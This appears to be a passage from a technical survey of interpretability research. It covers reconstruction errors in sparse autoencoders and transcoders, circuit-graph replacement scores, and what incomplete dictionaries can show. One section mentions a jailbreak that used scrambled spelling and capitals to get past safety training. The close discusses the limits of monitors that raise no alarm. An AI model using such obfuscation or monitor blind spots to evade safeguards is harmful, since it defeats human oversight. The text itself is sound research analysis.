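Researchers can also use the MLP's own neurons as nodes. The error node at each layer and token then represents all the neurons they left out of the graph, so its contents are much clearer than those of a transcoder's error node. If the graph includes every neuron, the error nodes are empty and the replacement score is 1.

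Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs of neurons with graphs of transcoder latents on 30 prompts, using equal numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than the strongest neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Ameisen and colleagues had found a clearer gap in their own models, where both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons above a threshold.

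On this measure, the weaker neurons carry more influence than the best transcoders miss. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski measured changes in the model's predictions, the strongest neurons did better than transcoders. Both results can be right, because the neurons had a trained correction in that test, and the replacement score counts all influence along the way, including opposing effects that cancel before they reach the output.

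The two kinds of graph overlap considerably in late layers. In the last third of each model's layers, neuron-aligned latents made up at least 40% of the latent nodes for eight of the nine sets of transcoders and about 38% for the ninth. In the first third, they made up at most 33%. Much of the influence that a transcoder graph explains in late layers may therefore run through close copies of the model's own neurons.

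A neuron graph with a lower replacement score can still be used to find neurons that affect behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to look for the neurons that make Gemma 3 27B express distress after users repeatedly reject its answers to impossible puzzles. They selected 41 neurons and reversed and amplified their outputs. The share of conversations with a high distress rating fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness did not change.

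### A prompt on which almost every node was an error

Averages over ordinary text hide prompts on which the method fails almost completely. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for a macro that searches for passwords, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past its safety training. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers saw latents related to refusal activate at the start of the reply, but they couldn't trace what had activated them.

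They suggest that the transcoder predicts the MLPs poorly here because the text is so unlike its training data. The model clearly extracted enough meaning from the scrambled words to refuse, but we can't tell from the graph whether the MLPs did this with rare features the dictionary lacks or with many weakly active neurons.

The replacement score can also be low because researchers chose to explain only part of a graph. Birardi and Paulo studied the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" on Gemma 2 2B, using an open cross-layer transcoder. They compared their automated method's grouping of latents with an existing one made by hand.

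| | Latents in groups | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grouping | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Grouping by hand | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

These scores count everything outside the groups as unexplained, including latents that the transcoder did find, so they aren't comparable with scores for whole graphs. Still, a small part of the influence can be enough to control an answer. The researchers took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the latents for the original state and amplified those from the Dallas graph. The 21 latents chosen by hand changed the model's answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 states, the automated grouping did so for 40, and randomly chosen latents for none. The researchers counted a success if any of several combinations of groups worked.

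### What the share of influence does not measure

Absolute values can make an important error look minor when other contributions cancel. Suppose four latents contribute 3, −2.5, 2 and −1.5 to a later latent, and an error node contributes 1. The error makes up 10% of the total absolute contribution. But the four latents' contributions sum to just 1, so the error supplies half of the later latent's net input of 2.

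Taking absolute values can also make harmless noise look important. If 400 error nodes each contribute 0.01 with a random sign, their absolute values add up to 4, but their signed sum is typically only about 0.2 in size. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, but the graph would then ignore inhibition.

This problem particularly affects the search for weak, widely spread computation. If 2,000 neurons left out of the dictionary each contribute 0.01 to a later latent, again with random signs, they would have a total weight of 20 as separate nodes. As one error node, they would typically have a weight of about 0.4, because the weight is the absolute value of their sum and most of the contributions cancel. The influence attributed to the same computation can therefore differ about fifty-fold, depending only on how researchers divide it into nodes. The size of the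 error share doesn't show whether there is a lot of weak computation or none at all.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a graph can't show what produced them. In the small graph above, 0.44 of the influence starts at error nodes, but in the real model that influence also comes from the prompt. Some of it may pass through F1. If F1 changes the next MLP's input, it can also change the part of that MLP's output that the transcoder misses. The score of 0.56 would then understate F1's total influence.

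Missing latents can also make a pattern in the graph hard to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen 3 models sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number to come. They found latents for that number more often when it was between 1 and 3. They can't tell whether the models lack special features for larger numbers or the transcoders miss them.

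The graph may misdescribe the model because, as the Jacobian comparison showed, a transcoder may not respond to changes as the MLP does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this across layers by making the same change to the original model and to the version with transcoders and fixed errors. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Some of this mismatch is expected, because the real error would change with the MLP's input, while the graph keeps it fixed.

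The largest dictionaries had better replacement and completeness scores than smaller ones, but they were slightly less faithful when the researchers changed earlier latents. So a smaller error share doesn't guarantee that a graph is closer to the model's real computation.

Cross-layer transcoders show how this can happen. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph includes latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that repeatedly strengthen each other, which the cross-layer graph omits. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate, even though having fewer steps tends to raise its replacement score. Shabalin and Piotrowski found tentative evidence of the same problem in two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less closely it tended to match any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93.

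A graph can also omit important computation without counting it as error. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the graph is built with attention patterns held fixed. The graph would omit this computation even if the transcoder were perfect and the replacement score were 1.

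Experiments on individual latents give some support to the graphs. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first latent from the real model. But setting latents to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's output, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their original strength. They suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism. If the error carries some of the rest, setting a latent to zero would leave that part in place.

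## Does the missing part change what the model does?

A circuit graph only estimates the error's influence. Researchers measure it directly by replacing the original activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and checking how much the model's predictions change. They can also add back parts of the error to see which ones matter.

Removing the error usually makes predictions worse, often by more than a random change of the same size would. It is harder to tell whether the harm comes from information the reconstruction lacks or from something wrong the dictionary added. Most of these tests use SAEs on the residual stream, so they give little direct evidence about MLPs.

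### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, a researcher compared SAE errors with random changes of the same size in GPT-2 small. The researcher replaced each token's activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the activation, then measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. Over 2 million tokens, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the SAE's reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer.

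The gap did not come from reconstructions being too short, and it did not depend on errors adding up across neighbouring tokens. When the researcher changed just one token in each passage, the KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as high for the reconstruction as for a random error. For SAEs trained on attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The researcher called the residual-stream errors pathological because they seemed to do systematic damage that random errors did not.

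However, a random direction is an undemanding baseline. For a small change δ to the activation,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F gives the predictions' sensitivity to changes in each direction. A random change spreads evenly over all directions, including those that later layers barely use. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary almost entirely along 100 of them, and the predictions are four times as sensitive to those 100 as to the rest. The average sensitivity is then (100 × 4 + 900 × 1)/1,000 = 1.3. An error that stays within the 100 directions meets a sensitivity of 4, so its KL divergence is about three times as high as a random change's.

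According to Engels and colleagues, Heimersheim and Mendel and Lee and Heimersheim later used a more realistic baseline, moving the activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Compared with this baseline, the SAE errors no longer did unusual damage.

So SAE errors seem to be about as disruptive as ordinary differences between activations. This still counts against the idea that they are mostly noise in directions the model ignores, since such noise would be less disruptive. But it doesn't show that the error contains computation, because the dictionary's latents write along directions the model uses, so the dictionary's own mistakes would also lie in those directions.

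### How much worse do the predictions get?

Researchers often report the share of the loss that an SAE recovers:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE(S) − CE(x)) / (CE(0) − CE(x))

CE is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over tokens. CE(x) is the loss of the original model, CE(S) is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and CE(0) is the loss when the activations are set to zero.

Setting the residual stream to zero ruins the predictions, so the share of loss recovered tends to be high. If the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.2 with the SAE and 10 with zeros, the SAE recovers 97.5% of the loss, even though perplexity rises by 22%.

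*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) proposed measuring the damage in training compute instead. By this estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually left a model predicting text no better than one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because lower losses are much harder to reach. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion is difficult because it requires finding the right scaling curve for each model.

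*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for the SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. With that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as it had after 10% of its training. This figure measures only the quality of the predictions, so it doesn't show that the SAE loses what the model learned last.

### Which part of the error does the damage?

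Engels and colleagues took SAEs of many sizes and sparsities at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to each SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much of the extra loss disappeared. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, although the linear error may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

We can work out what the model was running on in each case from the identity given earlier. If L(x) is the best linear prediction of the SAE's output S(x), the linear error is x − L(x) and the nonlinear error is L(x) − S(x). Therefore

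S(x) + nonlinear error = L(x)

S(x) + linear error = x + [S(x) − L(x)]

With the nonlinear error restored, the model runs on L(x), a fixed linear map of its own activations, and the latents no longer contribute. Any remaining damage comes from directions the map has weakened or mixed together. With the linear error restored instead, the model runs on its true activations plus the part of the SAE's output that isn't linear in x, and that added part causes the remaining damage.

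Both kinds of change therefore affect the predictions. But neither corresponds to a single cause, because missing features alone produced both linear and nonlinear error in the random-vector model described earlier. We can't tell from the experiment whether either part of the error contains a dense component.

### Removing errors from a verb-agreement circuit

Average loss combines all of a model's behaviours, so it may hide large effects on particular ones. In 2025, a team studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must be plural, such as "go". They built a circuit from SAE latents and error nodes, using the method of Marks, Rager and colleagues, and measured its faithfulness with the formula given earlier. They removed an error by setting it to its average over the dataset.

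Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs did much more damage than removing those of the SAEs on MLP and attention outputs. This comparison is the closest these tests come to testing an MLP dictionary, and it suggests that an MLP SAE's error matters less for this choice than a residual-stream SAE's. This is partly expected, because the residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers.

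When the team removed the residual-stream errors on the last word, at every layer except the final two, faithfulness fell to 0.13. When they then set the 25 most important latents in layers around 18 and 19 back to their original values, it rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. So most of the damage seems to pass through latents that the SAEs do capture, but that the model can't compute correctly without the errors in earlier layers. The errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and removing only those cut faithfulness to about 0.3.

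The team's preferred explanation is that the model builds up some features over several layers, and the SAEs can't detect the unfinished versions. But the restored latents might only make up for something that normally travels by another route. The errors could also contain complete features that the SAEs miss, or older and weaker copies of features they capture.

A commenter suggested a simpler explanation. Removing the error may produce activations unlike any that later layers received in training, and those layers may fail for that reason alone. One of the researchers replied that swapping in the errors from a sentence that needed the other verb form raised that form's score. The errors therefore carried information about the sentence. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection, though both effects could be present.

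#### Information in the error isn't necessarily missing information

The reconstruction error can carry information about a feature even if the dictionary has a latent for it, because the latent may reconstruct only part of the feature's strength. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could then detect the feature from the part left in the error.

The same team trained probes on statements such as "Alice: The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa". The probes were meant to detect basic properties, such as whether the statement was true, and combinations, such as whether exactly one of two properties held. At first, probes trained on the SAE's error were more accurate than those trained on its reconstruction or on the full residual stream. This seemed to support the idea that the error stores combinations of features that an SAE has no latents for.

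The advantage depended on how the team trained the probes. The training method was sensitive to vector length, and the errors were only about half as long as the reconstructions. With ordinary logistic regression, all the probes improved, and those trained on the full residual stream did best. So probes can read information from the error, but there is no sign that they work better on it than on the original activation.

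### An SAE that improved the predictions

Removing an SAE's error can lower the loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Llama 3.2 1B that reconstructs one layer, chosen for each token. They chose the layer where small changes to the activation would most affect the prediction, as measured by the gradient of the next token's log-probability. With 64 active latents, the SAE's reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.20, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10.

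Choosing the layer this way uses the correct next token, which could have given the method an unfair advantage. But when Zeng and colleagues used the model's own most likely token instead, the loss still fell by 0.21.

They attribute the improvement to the SAE discarding content irrelevant to the prediction. The average absolute cosine similarity between the SAE's error and the gradient was 0.0103, compared with an expected 0.0176 for random directions in the model's 2,048 dimensions. It was 0.0329 for the original activations and 0.0420 for the reconstructions.

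These numbers are all tiny because the gradient is only one direction in a 2,048-dimensional space. Nearly all of any SAE's error would be perpendicular to it. The gradient also approximates the effect of only very small changes, and removing the whole reconstruction error is a large change.

The researchers then split the error into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient and added each back to the reconstruction.

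| Activation used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original activation | about 3.98 |
| SAE reconstruction | 3.78 |
| Reconstruction plus parallel part of the error | 3.67 |
| Reconstruction plus perpendicular part of the error | 4.11 |

The value for the original activation is calculated from the 0.20 improvement. Zeng and colleagues emphasise that restoring the perpendicular part raises the loss by 0.33. But adding the perpendicular part to the reconstruction gives the original activation without the parallel part. About 0.20 of the rise therefore comes from undoing the SAE's improvement, and the other 0.13 from leaving out the parallel part. The parallel part makes up well under 0.1% of the error's squared length, so an error's size can be a very poor guide to its effect.

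A lower loss also doesn't mean the reconstruction preserves what the model does. If the original model gives the right token a probability of 50% and the altered model gives it 90%, the loss on that token falls by 0.59, but the prediction has changed substantially. The KL divergence from the original predictions was about 4.5 times as high with this SAE as with the TopK SAE. When the researchers trained its decoder to match the original predictions more closely, the KL divergence fell by 80%, and the improvement in loss disappeared.

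So this result is consistent with the experiments in which removing the error changed the predictions. Removing the error changed them here too, in a direction that happened to suit the test text. The studies also used different models and layers, and the verb experiment removed errors from many layers at once and measured a single choice. Nobody seems to have run all these tests on one dictionary, so we can't separate the effects of the dictionary, the layer and the task.

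### Errors that build up over layers

When dictionaries replace several layers at once, each one after the first receives inputs that the earlier ones have altered. Suppose each of 18 layers adds an independent error with a squared length of 1. If later layers pass these errors on unchanged, the total squared error is 18. If each later layer instead lengthens the errors it receives by 10%, the total is about 142.

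This problem affects transcoders whenever they run without error nodes. Without them, Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders matched the original model's top token on only half of the harder prompts. Error nodes correct the output on one input, but the transcoders' responses to a change still differ more from the original model's in later layers.

One possible remedy is to train transcoders on the model's final predictions, so that they learn to avoid the errors that change those predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, replacing all four MLPs at once. During training, some transcoders read clean inputs from the original model, while others read a residual stream that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. They then tested both kinds of transcoder on both kinds of input.

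| Inputs during training | Rise in loss, clean inputs | Rise in loss, accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| With accumulated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The transcoders did well only in the condition they were trained in. A rise of 0.18 nats in cross-entropy loss increases perplexity by 20%, while a rise of 2.9 to 3.5 nats multiplies it by 18 to 33. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

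Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose the first MLP should write 3 along some direction and the second should write 2. If the first transcoder writes only 2, the second can learn to write 3, so the total is still 5. On a clean input, the first contribution is the correct 3, but the second transcoder may still write 3, for a total of 6. Both transcoders misrepresent their MLPs, although the model's predictions looked right during training. The same concern applies to the pruned neurons whose trained correction gave a low KL divergence despite a high FVU.

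Transcoders trained on one layer at a time were more reliable. Replacing a single MLP with one raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, and replacing all four MLPs raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. The four individual increases would add up to 0.52 to 0.76, so replacing all four together raised the loss at most moderately more than that sum. A model with many more layers could behave quite differently.

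### Parts that matter only in combination

The main method in the same study splits the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues broke each of the model's 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. They trained a separate network to predict which pieces each token needs. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and a token needed 205 on average.

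The pieces add up almost exactly to the original weights, so the unexplained part of the computation consists of known pieces. Researchers can remove the supposedly unnecessary ones and see whether the model's behavior changes.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
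| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

Removing the roughly 9,800 pieces that the network predicted to be unnecessary for a token raised the loss by 0.22. These pieces may each contribute a little, as we would expect from weak, widely spread computation. But the network's predictions may instead have been wrong about a few important pieces, which would have the same effect on the average loss. Removing pieces in groups of increasing predicted importance would help distinguish the two explanations.

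The researchers also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the unnecessary pieces. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the output no longer resembled the original model's.

This doesn't prove that the model normally relies on those pieces. Many small, accidental interactions may cancel out in the intact model, and the search can remove just the ones that cancel the others. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues argue against demanding complete robustness, though they think future decompositions should be much more robust than theirs. Still, a set of parts can matter even if removing them individually, at random or even all together has little effect.

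The method's loss was more stable than the transcoders', rising by 0.32 to 0.42 whether the inputs were clean or contained accumulated errors. However, transcoders with 16 active latents did better when trained and run on clean inputs, raising the loss by only about 0.23.

### What an incomplete explanation can support

Even with a large error, researchers can often show that a mechanism is present, because they can leave the error in place while they test the latents. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did this by subtracting chosen latents from the original activation:

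x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ

The sum runs over the latents they removed, where zᵢ is the strength of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Whatever the SAE misses is unchanged in x′.

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active latents and removed them in 384 combinations. They used 256 of these to estimate each latent's effect, then predicted the effects of the other 128 combinations by adding the individual effects. Across three models and six behaviours, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations averaged 0.98. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the sum typically left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% for rotated directions that covered the same subspace.

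Results like these are good evidence that certain latents contribute to a behaviour, and of roughly how much they contribute, even if the dictionary is incomplete. But a latent's direction can include parts of other features, as in the example of the dog latent that absorbed some of the labrador direction, so removing the latent may also remove something that isn't covered by its label. The reconstruction error may also contain another mechanism for the same behaviour.

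An average can also make an explanation seem more general than it is. In the verb-agreement study, one circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.53 on sentences where the model strongly preferred the right verb. It worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. Calling it half of the mechanism would be misleading, because on many sentences the model evidently needs something the circuit lacks.

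It is much harder to show that a mechanism is absent. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is using some hidden mechanism, and that our dictionary would reveal it half the time. If we look and find nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

If the dictionary would reveal it 99% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.1%. We can't tell from the FVU which case we are in, because a mechanism that operates on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, even if the dictionary misses it entirely. The refusal of the scrambled request described earlier is a real example of a mechanism that the latents largely failed to reveal.

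Removing the error only partly tests whether it contributes to a behaviour. If the behaviour continues unchanged, the latents are enough to produce it on the prompts tested, but the error could still contain a backup mechanism or one that operates only in other situations. Stronger evidence that the error contains no such mechanism would require the output to stay the same under many different changes to the error, including changes chosen to alter the output. The search for damaging combinations of weights shows how hard that standard is to meet.

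Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand all of a model's mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable components. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

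Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and the concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Investigating a known incident mostly requires claims about what is present, such as which internal features drove a decision, and researchers can support these with an incomplete dictionary. The same is true of monitoring when it raises an alarm. But anyone who treats the lack of an alarm as evidence of safety is claiming that a problem is absent, and needs to know how often the monitor would catch it if it were there.
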